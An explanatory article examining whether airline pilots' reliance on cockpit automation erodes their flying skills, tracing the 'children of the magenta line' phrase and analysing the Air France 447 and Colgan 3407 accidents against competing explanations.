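# Airline pilots and cockpit automation as a test of generational deskilling

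## What is the "children of the magenta line" claim?

"Children of the magenta line" is a nickname for airline pilots who depend so heavily on cockpit automation that they fly poorly without it or are slow to take over from it. The magenta line is the programmed route on an airliner's navigation display. Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain and instructor, coined the phrase in a 1997 class, and aviation trainers have repeated his warning ever since. Airlines automated much of the pilot's skilled work decades before most professions automated theirs, so pilots offer a long record of what happens to people's skills once a machine does most of the work.

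Some people use the phrase to mean that pilots who once flew well have gone rusty. Others mean that younger pilots never learned to fly well. In his own class, Vanderburgh worried mainly about a third problem, crews who kept typing into a computer when they should have taken the controls. An accident or a simulator test that supports one of these complaints may have no bearing on the others.

### One descent, flown two ways

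Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet and a controller tells the crew to cross a certain point at 10,000 feet on the way to landing. Without automation, the pilot has to calculate where to start descending. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so losing 25,000 feet takes about 75 miles, plus perhaps ten more to slow to 250 knots, the American speed limit below 10,000 feet. A tailwind increases the distance. The pilot also has to work out how far away the point is by tuning in a radio beacon on the ground, reading off a bearing and a distance, and using them to picture where the aircraft is.

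The pilot then flies the descent by hand from the basic instruments, which pilots call raw-data flying. This involves reducing thrust, lowering the nose a few degrees and scanning attitude, airspeed, altitude, rate of descent and heading to correct small errors before they grow. All the way down, the pilot keeps calculating whether the aircraft has enough distance left to descend. At 20,000 feet it should have about 30 miles left to run, plus room to slow down. If it has only 22, it is too high and the pilot has to add drag. Near the airport, the pilot picks up two radio beams from the runway, the localizer for left and right and the glideslope for up and down, and holds the aircraft on both. On the usual three-degree slope at 140 knots, that means descending at a little over 700 feet a minute while the flaps and landing gear change how the aircraft handles.

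Automation arrived in stages, starting with the autopilot. 99% Invisible's *Children of the Magenta (Automation Paradox, pt. 1)*, a radio documentary, dates the earliest one to 1912, when the Sperry Corporation built a device that kept an aircraft straight and level; by the 1950s autopilots could follow a route. In the descent above, a simple autopilot holds the heading and rate of descent the pilot sets, so the pilot doesn't have to steer by hand but still has to do the arithmetic. The autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold a target speed.

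The flight director is easier to overlook. It calculates how far to pitch and bank and displays the result as guidance bars. Many count following the bars by hand as hand-flying, but the pilot no longer has to work out the correction from the separate instruments, which was a good part of the skill.

The flight management computer (FMC) took over most of the mental work. The crew type in the route and the 10,000-foot restriction, and the computer calculates where the descent should begin and, with the autopilot engaged, steers the aircraft down. The map display draws the route in magenta and shows the aircraft's position on it, so the pilot no longer has to work this out from bearings and distances. A NASA study by Earl Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses, published in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999), lists other things the new screens could show that round dials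 could not, including weather radar returns, the wind, and a prediction of where the aircraft was heading. Pilots call a cockpit with such screens a glass cockpit. Some Boeing 737-300s had an FMC but traditional dials instead of the screens.

The crew still has to choose what the autopilot does and check that it is doing it. An autopilot has different modes for holding a heading, holding a rate of descent, and following the FMC's planned path. The pilot has to know which mode is engaged, which target it is using, and which mode will take over next. AIN (2020) quotes Flight Safety Foundation guidance that pilots should keep these questions in mind whenever they give the system a command.

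Managing the automation gets hard when the plan changes. Hemant Bhana (AeroSafety World, 2010) sorted more than 560 reports that US airline crews had filed with NASA's incident reporting system between 1999 and 2009. In one recurring pattern, a controller changes the runway late, the pilots reprogram the computer, and nobody notices that the descent mode has changed or that the crossing restriction has dropped out. The aircraft then misses its altitude, an error that even pilots with good manual flying skills can make.

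### Vanderburgh's class

John Bone, who flew the Boeing 757 for 18 years, gives the fullest account of the origin in Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation*. In 1996 American Airlines asked Vanderburgh to investigate accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from "automation dependency". His group concluded that automation mismanagement had caused 68 percent of the events it analysed. Bone does not give the number of events or the criteria for blaming one on mismanagement, so the figure is hard to use as a measurement. The wording still shows that American saw the problem as "mismanagement" rather than "lost skill".

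The best-known accident behind the claim is the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995. The crew had accepted a late offer of a more direct approach and were hurrying. They selected a beacon in the FMC by its one-letter code, and the computer's first match was a different beacon, near Bogotá. The autopilot turned the aircraft towards it, out of the valley and over the mountains, while the descent continued. By the time the pilots noticed and turned back, high ground lay ahead. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people aboard. The Colombian investigators said one cause was the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the computer became confusing. The crew would not have needed unusual flying skill to notice the turn and abandon the approach.

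It is less clear how directly the Cali crash led to the class. In AVweb's *Masters of the Magenta Line*, a flight instructor describes the class as a video that American made two years after the crash, and says the airline also changed its operating procedures in response to the crash. Bone's account mentions a series of events but does not name Cali. The crash was probably the most serious of several events that led to the class.

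Vanderburgh taught the class in April 1997 at the airline's training academy in Dallas. According to Bone's summary, the class described three levels of automation. The pilot flies the aircraft manually at the lowest level and gives the autopilot short-term instructions, such as a heading or a rate of descent, at the middle level. At the highest level, the flight management computer (FMC) commands the autopilot for hours at a time. The pilot should step down a level when things go wrong or get complicated.

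In one of Bone's examples, a new route arrives in the middle of a computer-managed descent. The pilot should first select a rate of descent, and a heading if needed, and only then start typing, because setting a knob takes a second or two, while typing a route can occupy both pilots as the aircraft flies in a mode that neither of them may have chosen. If the runway changes at the last minute with the airport in sight, or if there is a traffic conflict, the pilot should stop using the computer altogether and fly. Deener, in *Magenta line*, a 2023 column for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, recalls Vanderburgh describing a pilot who tried to dodge another aircraft with the autopilot's vertical speed mode.

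One reader of Bone's article objected that the lowest level should be raw-data flying, without the flight director, because a pilot who follows the director's bars by hand gets no practice at reading the instruments. Another reader's airline defines the levels that way. The distinction matters for evidence because pilots who say they hand-fly often may be exercising only part of the skill in question.

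### What he said, and to whom

In the passage that people quote, Vanderburgh probably said "Children of the Magenta", without "line" at the end. In the part of the recording that 99% Invisible broadcast, his words are "we have become what I call, Children of the Magenta". In the next sentence he describes pilots who think they need magenta lines on the map and a "magenta bar that's steering us toward that line", meaning the flight director. His "magenta" therefore covered the guidance bars as well as the map, and the longer version narrowed it. The writer in AVweb also remembers the short form and says that it morphed into the long one, but Bone gives the long form as the title of the class, so it may be just as old.

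He said "we", and he told any pilots who recognised themselves not to be defensive, because "in the industry, we created you like this". He was a senior instructor talking to colleagues about a habit that their own training had given them.

Those colleagues had mostly learned on older aircraft. Bone says the pilots who moved to the 757 came from the DC-8, the DC-9 and the Boeing 727, all jets with round dials. Many failed the course or chose to go back, and one senior captain said he had felt "like a dog watching TV" in his first week. Below the article, a man identifying himself as Vanderburgh's junior partner in the classes says the pilots they taught are only now reaching the end of their airline careers. The article dates from 2020, and US airline pilots must retire at 65. A pilot who reached that age in 2020 would have been about 42 at the time of the class, old enough to have learned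 to fly before glass cockpits were common.

The NASA study in the Flight Safety Foundation's digest suggests the same thing, though it took place at Continental Airlines, not American. It followed pilots moving to the 757 between 1993 and 1997. Most were entering their first glass cockpit. They were generally positive about the automation but worried about losing basic airmanship, which implies that they already had it.

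So the 1997 class is testimony about experienced pilots. Vanderburgh did tell his audience to turn off the autopilot and autothrottles when conditions allowed, and to maintain their skills. But his slide, as Bone reports it, defines an automation-dependent pilot as one who picks the wrong level of automation for the task and loses track of the situation, often after becoming overloaded. A pilot could fit that definition and still fly well by hand. Neither the slide nor the broadcast extracts describe a pilot who never learned those skills.

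### How the phrase came to mean the young

People then began applying the phrase to pilots Vanderburgh had not been addressing. Satellite navigation and glass cockpits spread to small private aircraft around the turn of the century, and according to AVweb the slogan arrived at about the same time. Instructors could apply it to students who had seen a magenta line from their first lesson. In 2023 Deener described it as shorthand for pilots who manage systems but lack "stick-and-rudder" skill, and as an epithet in arguments about "real pilots" and "kids these days". She thought pilots who do not understand their automation may be as dangerous as pilots who depend on it.

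The wider public met the phrase in June 2015, when Slate's *Air France Flight 447 and the Safety Paradox of Automated Cockpits* (2015) cross-posted the radio documentary. The programme paired Vanderburgh's recording with the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and included an interview with William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot. Langewiesche said that automation brings about "the erosion of skills or the lack of skills in the first place", and that this brings more automation. The generational claim, that the skills are lacking "in the first place", is his. Rupert (2015), in *Automation Dependency*, a web developer's post from the same month, used the remark to ask whether the same thing was happening to programmers. Nine years later *Children Of The Magenta* (2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, attributed Langewiesche's sentence to Vanderburgh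 and dated it to 1997. Rudis, in *Children Of The MagentAI*, a paper of December 2025, attributes to Vanderburgh the observation that automation was creating "a generation of aviators" who depended on the line.

The generational claim could still be right, but nobody can cite the 1997 class as early evidence for it. A Boeing 737 pilot who commented on Bone's article thought the experienced captains of 2020 were the real children of the magenta of Vanderburgh's day, while the new first officers handled the FMC easily but lacked the fundamentals of flying. That is one pilot's impression, but he recognized that the two groups had different problems.

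### Bainbridge's argument

The generational claim has a better source than Vanderburgh. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the reasoning fourteen years before his class. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates whatever he can. The operators keep the tasks he could not work out how to automate. In practice, they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

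Taking over requires two kinds of skill, and she argued that the new job undermines both. One is manual control. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot the target and oscillate around it. Physical skill deteriorates without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". This loss is worse because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

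The other kind is knowledge of how the process behaves, which operators need to diagnose a fault or devise a response. People retrieve it well only if they use it often. Bainbridge also held that it develops only through use, with feedback on what worked, and that people would understand little of classroom teaching without practical exercises and remember even less. She applied this to the first automated plants, whose monitors were former manual operators. There was some concern, she wrote, that those plants were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

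Bainbridge offered no data for that sentence, and she worded it cautiously. Her prediction rests on the premise that people gain a skill only by practising it, so if the job no longer provides the practice, newcomers will not gain the skill on the job. They could still gain it elsewhere. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. She ended her discussion of training by noting the irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Pilots are a less extreme case than her plant operators, since even a cadet controls an aircraft by hand before joining an airline. Her argument cannot settle whether that early practice is enough, which is an empirical question.

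Airlines did reproduce the arrangement she described. At a discussion reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to take over and fly manually during malfunctions, yet normally requires them to engage the automation from takeoff.

Retellings often omit another of Bainbridge's points, that a monitor who must suddenly take over has no running picture of the process and will decide badly until there has been time to build one. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This problem is separate from lost skill, and even a superb pilot would have it after not following the flight closely. A fumbled takeover alone is therefore weak evidence that the pilot cannot fly.

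### Three claims, and what would test them

Skill decay is the claim that pilots lose, through disuse, an ability they once had. The natural way to test it is to measure the same pilots at different times, or to compare pilots who have kept hand-flying with pilots who once met the same standard but have not kept it up. The pilots should fly without automation and know in advance that they will, since otherwise the results would also reflect surprise and confusion. If decay is the right explanation, some practice should bring the skill back fairly quickly. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, ran a simulator experiment on experienced airline pilots that bears on this claim.

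Never-skilling is the claim that pilots who trained with automation did not acquire the ability at all. Measuring the same pilots over time cannot detect it, because a pilot who was mediocre at 25 and is equally mediocre at 45 shows no decline. The evidence has to come from comparing cohorts, ideally with a record of what each could do at the end of training. The pilots compared should have similar total experience and similar recent practice but differ in how they learned, because a first officer with 1,500 hours will usually fly less well than a captain with 15,000, and would have done so in 1960. Their response to retraining would also help, since people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learn it.

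The claim closest to Vanderburgh's own is that pilots still have their flying skills but use automation poorly, by choosing the wrong mode, failing to notice a change of mode, or relying on the computer for too long. To test this, researchers would leave the automation on, give the crew an unexpected late change, and record when they switch to a lower level of automation. If the same crew fly well when told to fly by hand, lost skill is not the explanation. AeroSafety World's *Automation Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports related evidence from a US working group's interviews, in which some pilots said that after a sudden change of clearance they had struggled to get back to the best flight path using the automated modes alone.

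Bhana's survey in AeroSafety World fits this last claim. It covered about 270 pilots at one US airline, most of them aged between 41 and 60. Ninety-three percent were confident or very confident that they could turn everything off and hand-fly in any weather. But only 40 percent said that they switched the automation off more than 60 percent of the time when they had fallen behind the aircraft with the autopilot on. Thirty-eight percent said that after an instruction to fly direct to a waypoint, they seldom or never switched the display to a view that would confirm the aircraft was going to the right one, which is close to the error at Cali.

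Bhana read the survey as mostly good news because the pilots reported careful habits wherever the airline's manual gave clear instructions. The airline also encouraged hand-flying, which may explain the pilots' confidence. The survey relied on self-reports and measured confidence rather than skill, so it cannot rule out that the pilots' skills had decayed. It does show that the pilots believed they could fly by hand but often did not choose to when they fell behind.

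All three claims can be true of the same crew, so it is hard to tell which of them an accident supports. When a crew stalls a flyable aircraft, the pilots may have forgotten the recovery, never learned it properly, or misunderstood what the automation was doing, and the flight recorder captures the same control inputs in each case. People who argue for the magenta-line claim still rely mostly on accidents, especially Air France 447 and Colgan 3407 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013.

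## Did Air France 447 crash because its pilots could not fly by hand?

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The 2015 radio documentary understandably paired Vanderburgh's recording with this accident. The autopilot disconnected, a pilot took over by hand, and within about a minute the aircraft was stalling, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

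Poor hand-flying started the accident, but the pilot's listed training included no hand-flying at the altitude where he was flying. None of the crew recognised the stall in the more than three minutes that followed. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

### From the iced probes to the sea

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330's three probes are heated, but at high altitude a dense cloud of ice crystals can block them for a minute or two. Flight 447 met such conditions at 35,000 feet, eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two copilots were at the controls, the younger flying from the right seat and the older monitoring from the left.

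At 02:10:05 UTC the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust followed a few seconds later. The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, envelope protection prevents the A330 from stalling even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning. In the version that took effect here, moving the stick sideways moved the roll controls directly instead of commanding a rate of roll.

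The younger copilot said "I have the controls". A gust had started the aircraft rolling right, and he moved the stick left and back. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. He then made large roll inputs, almost from one stop to the other, and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise. At 02:10:16 the older copilot said they had lost the airspeed readings and were in alternate law. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The younger copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and slowed by about 50 knots.

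By 02:10:49 the situation looked recoverable. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for 29 seconds but had now been correct again for 13. The roll was under control, the nose had come down to about 6 degrees, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was just under 5 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The younger copilot set full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft reached 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees and started to fall.

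The captain returned at 02:11:42. Within seconds, the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The aircraft was passing 35,000 feet, descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 02:14:28 with its nose still 16 degrees up.

The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds with the pilot's inputs, then without them. Without the inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. So the pilot's inputs caused the climb, and the aircraft needed only small corrections in those seconds to keep its wings level.

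### The three pilots

The magenta-line claim is about how pilots were formed, so their histories matter. The BEA lists each man's experience and training in detail.

| | Captain | Older copilot (left seat, monitoring) | Younger copilot (right seat, flying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 37 | 32 |
| First licence | 1974 | 1992 | 2000 |
| Total hours | 10,988 | 6,547 | 2,936 |
| Hours on type | 1,747 | 4,479 | 807 |
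| Landings in previous six months | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Earlier airliners | Nord 262, Caravelle, A300, A320, Boeing 737-200 | A320 | A320 |
| Unreliable-airspeed exercises | A320 in 1997, in a session that also covered flight at 35,000 feet; A330 in 2008 | A330 in December 2008 | A330 in February 2009 |
| Stall training on airliners | Stall from level flight at 33,000 feet (A300); stall and recovery, and a low-speed demonstration (A320) | Effect of buffeting in alternate law (A320) | The same, plus recognising and countering an approach to stall (A320) |

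Only the captain had started his career in older cockpits. He had flown many light aircraft and turboprops, worked as an instructor and held a mountain rating before joining an airline. In their airline careers, both copilots had flown only Airbuses with envelope protection, so they were the two pilots on Flight 447 who could most plausibly be called children of the magenta line.

But neither copilot had learned to fly by relying on the autopilot. French pilots learned to recover from stalls in light aircraft, and examiners tested them on it. The younger copilot also held a glider licence. He had therefore practised basic handling by hand, and never-skilling can apply to him only in the narrower sense that he may never have learned to hand-fly at cruising altitude. The training the BEA lists for the two copilots includes no hand-flying at that altitude.

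The copilots also behaved differently despite their common background. The older one saw the climb and called for a descent while the younger one was still pulling back on the stick. The captain makes a poor comparison because he was absent for the first minute and a half. He did not identify the stall when he returned, but by then the aircraft was already falling, its speed displays were failing, and its stall warning was about to stop. Bainbridge's point about operators who take over without an up-to-date understanding of the process fits him well.

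### Hand control

The BEA summarised the accident as a sequence of six events: (1) the airspeed readings disagreed; (2) the pilot's inappropriate inputs destabilised the flight path; (3) the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it; (4) the monitoring pilot noticed the deviation late, and the flying pilot corrected it too little; (5) the crew did not identify the approaching stall; and (6) they never diagnosed the stall itself. The second event and half of the fourth were problems of handling, while the third, fifth and sixth were failures to recognise what was happening.

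Still, the handling was bad. The pilot made large roll inputs and pulled up sharply from level flight, as Bainbridge expected of an inexperienced operator. Such inputs are more dangerous at high altitude. An extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots on takeoff or approach, but about 25 knots in the cruise. At Flight 447's speed, the normal angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning. A pilot used to hand-flying near airports would have had to make much finer movements in the cruise.

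To show that he once had this skill and lost it, someone would need an earlier record of him handling an A330 well at high altitude, and the investigators describe none. Long-haul flying did give him little practice near the ground. He had made 16 landings in 368 hours over six months. That could have dulled his handling in general, but he can't have lost a cruise-altitude skill that nobody had taught him.

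Air France had some warning of the problem. In 2006 an internal commission, set up after several accidents and incidents, reviewed events at the airline since 1985. It found that the piloting abilities of "long-haul and/or ab initio pilots are sometimes weak". Ab initio pilots are trained by an airline from the start, much like cadets in other countries. The finding does not clearly support the generational claim, though it is often read that way, because it combines two groups whose weaknesses may have different causes. Long-haul pilots' skills may decay because they seldom land, while ab initio pilots may be weak because of how they were trained. The BEA's account of the finding includes no measurements that would separate the two groups.

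### Recognising the stall

The crew had good evidence that the aircraft was stalled. According to Airbus, the signs of a stall are buffeting, weak pitch control, difficulty controlling roll and a descent that the pilot cannot reduce. Flight 447 vibrated for two minutes, rolled as far as 40 degrees and fell at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and for a time its engines were close to full power. A pilot who put those signs together could have recognized the stall without any airspeed display. This is the strongest argument for eroded airmanship, and it concerns knowledge of how an aircraft behaves more than skill at flying by hand.

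Several cues suggested the opposite, however, and the stall warning was the most misleading. Below an indicated speed of 60 knots, the system treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turned the warning off. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its indicated speed fell below that limit, and the warning stopped. When the younger copilot correctly pushed the nose down at about 02:12:17, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack.

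The pilots also had reasons to distrust the stall warning before it stopped. A 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of faulty speed or altitude readings. In November 2008 Air France told its A330 and A340 pilots about six recent cases of lost airspeed, and noted that the warning had sounded although the crews had felt no approach to a stall. The warnings were mostly genuine, however. The BEA studied similar cases and could explain every activation by turbulence, cruising speed and alternate law.

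A pilot might even have suspected that the aircraft was flying too fast. Flying theory courses still taught that excessive speed could cause kinds of damage that no longer affect most modern aircraft. At a training symposium in December 2008, Airbus told operators that crews could confuse a low-speed stall with high-speed buffeting, but did not tell them that high-speed buffeting does not occur on its fly-by-wire aircraft.

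The flight director also displayed misleading guidance. Its bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and reappeared automatically whenever two of them matched. From 02:10:26 to 02:10:36, the bars were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. From 02:10:47 until 02:11:40, almost the whole time that the stall warning sounded continuously, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who followed them would have kept the nose up. It is unknown whether the pilot did so, because a flight recorder captures the positions of the bars and the movements of the stick, but not where the pilot was looking.

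The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires the crew to switch off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust, then set a known pitch and thrust. This would have removed the flight director bars, but the crew never started the procedure. All three pilots had practised it on the A330 within the previous 15 months, but the exercise was set shortly after takeoff, in normal law, with no alarms. In September 2008 Airbus had also told Air France that the steps pilots should perform from memory were for situations that threatened safety, and it did not consider unreliable airspeed in the cruise to be one of them.

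Stall training had a similar gap. Pilots saw a stall demonstrated at low altitude when they qualified on the A320, but did not return to it when they converted to long-haul aircraft or in recurrent training. They were taught to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the same time, and to expect to lose very little height. The younger copilot applied full thrust but increased the angle of attack. He may have been relying on a protection that was no longer active. In normal law, full thrust and a stick held back would not have stalled the aircraft, and he had spent his whole airline career on aircraft that flew in normal law almost all the time. But this is a guess, and his colleague had told him that the aircraft was no longer in normal law.

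Airbus's training manual treated practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because the aircraft had protections. This is the best evidence for never-skilling from Flight 447. The automation worked so well that Airbus saw no need to teach pilots what to do without it, and airlines trained them accordingly. But a decision about the syllabus is enough to explain this gap, without assuming that a generation of pilots flew poorly by hand, and later upset-recovery training could reverse it.

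### Who was in charge

Some of what went wrong had little to do with flying skill or automation. Before leaving the cockpit, the captain had made the younger copilot his relief, though that copilot had less than half the other's flying hours. Air France's manual required the relief pilot to stay in the right seat and fly. No regulation required training two copilots to run a cockpit without a captain, and the airline's rules for handling failures assigned the key decisions to the captain.

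The more experienced copilot had to correct a colleague who was nominally in command. He read out the system messages in no clear order, asked for a descent and called repeatedly for the captain. At 02:11:37 he took control, and his younger colleague took it back almost immediately without announcing it. Later both moved their sticks at the same time. A crew with excellent hand-flying skills could have had the same trouble.

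The accident also doesn't fit Vanderburgh's own complaint very well, since the automation disconnected itself and the pilot took manual control immediately. The only resemblance to the 1997 class is that the crew left the flight director on when they should have switched it off.

### Other crews who lost their airspeed

The BEA human factors group asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. Because the same type of probe had iced up on other flights, the investigators could study 13 cases on A330s and A340s in the cruise, from five airlines. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft changed to alternate law, and the flight director bars came back during the event. Nine crews got a stall warning. In one case the speed reading stayed invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Flight 447's left-hand display.

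All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. The pilots held a normal cruise attitude or descended. Five crews descended on purpose after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Apart from these deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

Yet these crews did little better at diagnosis. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. It also compared accounts from crews in 17 events, including two of the 13. Those pilots found the situation hard to analyse, and many had heard the stall warning but thought it inconsistent with what they saw.

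Many other crews were therefore confused too, but on Flight 447 a pilot pulled back on the stick. Other pilots had most of the same misleading cues and did not climb, which is evidence that the cues alone did not cause the crash. However, an A330 in this condition holds its pitch and altitude fairly well if nobody disturbs it, so a crew could come through by doing very little. The other pilots' restraint was correct, but it doesn't prove that they could have recovered from a stall.

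Another crew had also reacted as the younger copilot did. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, at least two probes iced up at 36,000 feet and both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and they kept their altitude within 600 feet through four rough minutes. The BEA left this flight out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew.

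Air France pilots reported nine such events between May 2008 and March 2009, and after the accident the airline found six more in its flight data. Adding these 15 to the nine studied cases from other airlines and the TAM flight gives at least 25 events that did not end in a crash. If a generation of pilots could not control an airliner by hand at altitude, one would expect more than one crash among so many events. But the BEA's study does not give the ages or training of the pilots involved. Perhaps most of them had learned on older aircraft, in which case their success would not be evidence about younger pilots.

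### The conviction on appeal

The BEA does not assign blame, and its 41 recommendations included changes to cockpit design, simulators, pilot training and the relief of the captain. French courts disagreed on whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both of manslaughter. According to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025), the judges had found negligence but no certain causal link between it and the crash. The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the trial but sought convictions on appeal. They accused Air France of failing to train crews in the procedure for iced probes.

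On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum 225,000 euros. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court found that Airbus had underestimated the problem with the probes and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and that Air France had failed to provide training and to inform its own pilots adequately. It did not rule out pilot error, but considered the crew insufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure". The presiding judge said the pilots "went as far as their abilities allowed, and nothing can be held against them".

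That finding is about who should answer for the pilots' limits, and it is compatible with the pilots having flown badly. The court's account suggests that they did so because the airline had not given them an ability they needed. This is closer to never-skilling than to decay, though the court blamed the training and not the years they had spent in automated cockpits. The judgment may be overturned, as both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

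## Do Colgan 3407 and Asiana 214 fit the claim?

The pilots of Colgan Air 3407 and Asiana 214 let their aircraft get dangerously slow on approach even though their speed displays were working, unlike the pilots of Air France 447, who lost their airspeed readings.

Colgan is a poor example of the magenta-line claim. The captain responded badly to a stall warning, but he had been failing flying tests since 1991, most of them in light aircraft. Asiana is a much better example. A pilot with nearly 10,000 hours misunderstood his autothrottle, at an airline that wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible.

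### How Colgan 3407 lost its speed

Colgan Air 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop flying from Newark to Buffalo, crashed into a house on the night of 12 February 2009. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground. The details come from *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

At 22:14:30 the aircraft levelled off at 2,300 feet and about 180 knots, with the autopilot holding the altitude. On the Q400 the pilots set engine power themselves. At about 22:16:00 the captain, who was flying, reduced power almost to idle to slow down. The crew then lowered the landing gear and moved the propeller levers fully forward, which both added drag. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay level. A pilot flying by hand would have had to pull back harder and harder, and would probably have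 noticed. The speed fell by about 50 knots in 25 seconds.

The speed display showed that the plane was getting too slow. A red and black bar marks the speeds that are too low, an arrow predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, and the digits turn red when the speed reaches the bar. Neither pilot mentioned any of these signs. At 22:16:27, at 131 knots, the stick shaker began vibrating the control columns to warn of an approaching stall, and the autopilot disconnected.

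The crew were also slowing towards a speed at which the stall warning was certain to sound. In icing conditions, Q400 pilots set a switch that makes the warning sound at a higher speed, and they are supposed to fly the approach 15 to 25 knots faster to stay clear of it. This crew had set the switch but had not entered the word "icing" when they requested their landing speeds, so the computer gave them 118 knots instead of 138.

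The warning came before the stall, so the captain had time to lower the nose and add power. He increased power, but within half a second the control columns moved back. The nose rose, the wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled 45 degrees left and then 105 degrees right. A stick pusher, which moves the column forward after a stall, activated three times, but the aircraft did not recover. Meanwhile, the first officer raised the flaps and then told the captain she had done so. The recording ended 27 seconds after the first warning.

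The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Colgan 3407 crash was the captain's response to the stick shaker. It listed four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their failure to follow the rule against nonessential conversation below 10,000 feet, the captain's failure to manage the flight effectively, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing and managing speeds in icing.

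### A weak pilot or an automated one?

The captain of Colgan 3407 was 47 and had 3,379 flight hours, 111 of them on the Q400. He earned his private licence in 1990, about a decade before glass cockpits spread to small aircraft. In 2004 he entered a first-officer programme at a Florida training academy, where he flew a small Beech turboprop. Colgan hired him the next year, when he had 618 flight hours, and he flew the Saab 340, another turboprop, until late 2008.

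He failed four flight tests for licences and ratings:

- In 1991 he failed his instrument rating, partly on an approach with some of the instruments covered.
- In 2002 he failed his commercial licence test on takeoffs, landings, go-arounds and performance manoeuvres, in a single-engine Cessna.
- In 2004 he failed his multi-engine test and had to repeat the entire flight portion.
- In 2007 he failed his airline transport pilot test on a landing with an engine failure.

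He passed each on a later attempt. Colgan also had him repeat part of his first check in 2005 and graded him unsatisfactory on a recurrent check in 2006. He left the 2002 and 2004 failures off his job application.

This record fits weak basic flying better than automation dependency. The pilot's skills could only have decayed if he had once flown well, and his record gives little sign that he did. Never-skilling would require a machine to have done the work during his training, but no machine landed the Cessna for him. An autopilot also can't have deprived him of practice at recovering from stalls, because airline pilots practise that only in training, not with passengers aboard.

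The record doesn't prove that he was a bad pilot, though. None of the listed failures was specifically for stall recovery. An instructor said he overcontrolled the roll in simulator exercises on unusual attitudes but then improved, and first officers who flew with him in the weeks before the crash called him competent.

The first officer fits the claim that young pilots never learned to fly even less well. She was 24, with 2,244 hours, 774 of them on the Q400. As a flight instructor on Piper light aircraft, she had taught or performed between 600 and 1,000 recoveries from approaching stalls. Colgan had hired her with 1,470 hours, just short of the 1,500 that became a US requirement after this crash. She raised the flaps, possibly out of habit from the Piper, where she would have done it herself during a recovery. But on the Piper she would have raised them in stages as the speed increased,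 and on the Q400 she should have waited for the captain's command.

Automation did play a part before the warning, since the autopilot flew the aircraft towards a stall while neither pilot watched the speed. This lapse in monitoring involved only a simple autopilot function. It also had other explanations, as the pilots had been chatting about the first officer's experience of icing and other first officers' promotions. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, noted in his slides *The anatomy of an accident* (2010) that their conversation had delayed the approach briefing and checklists.

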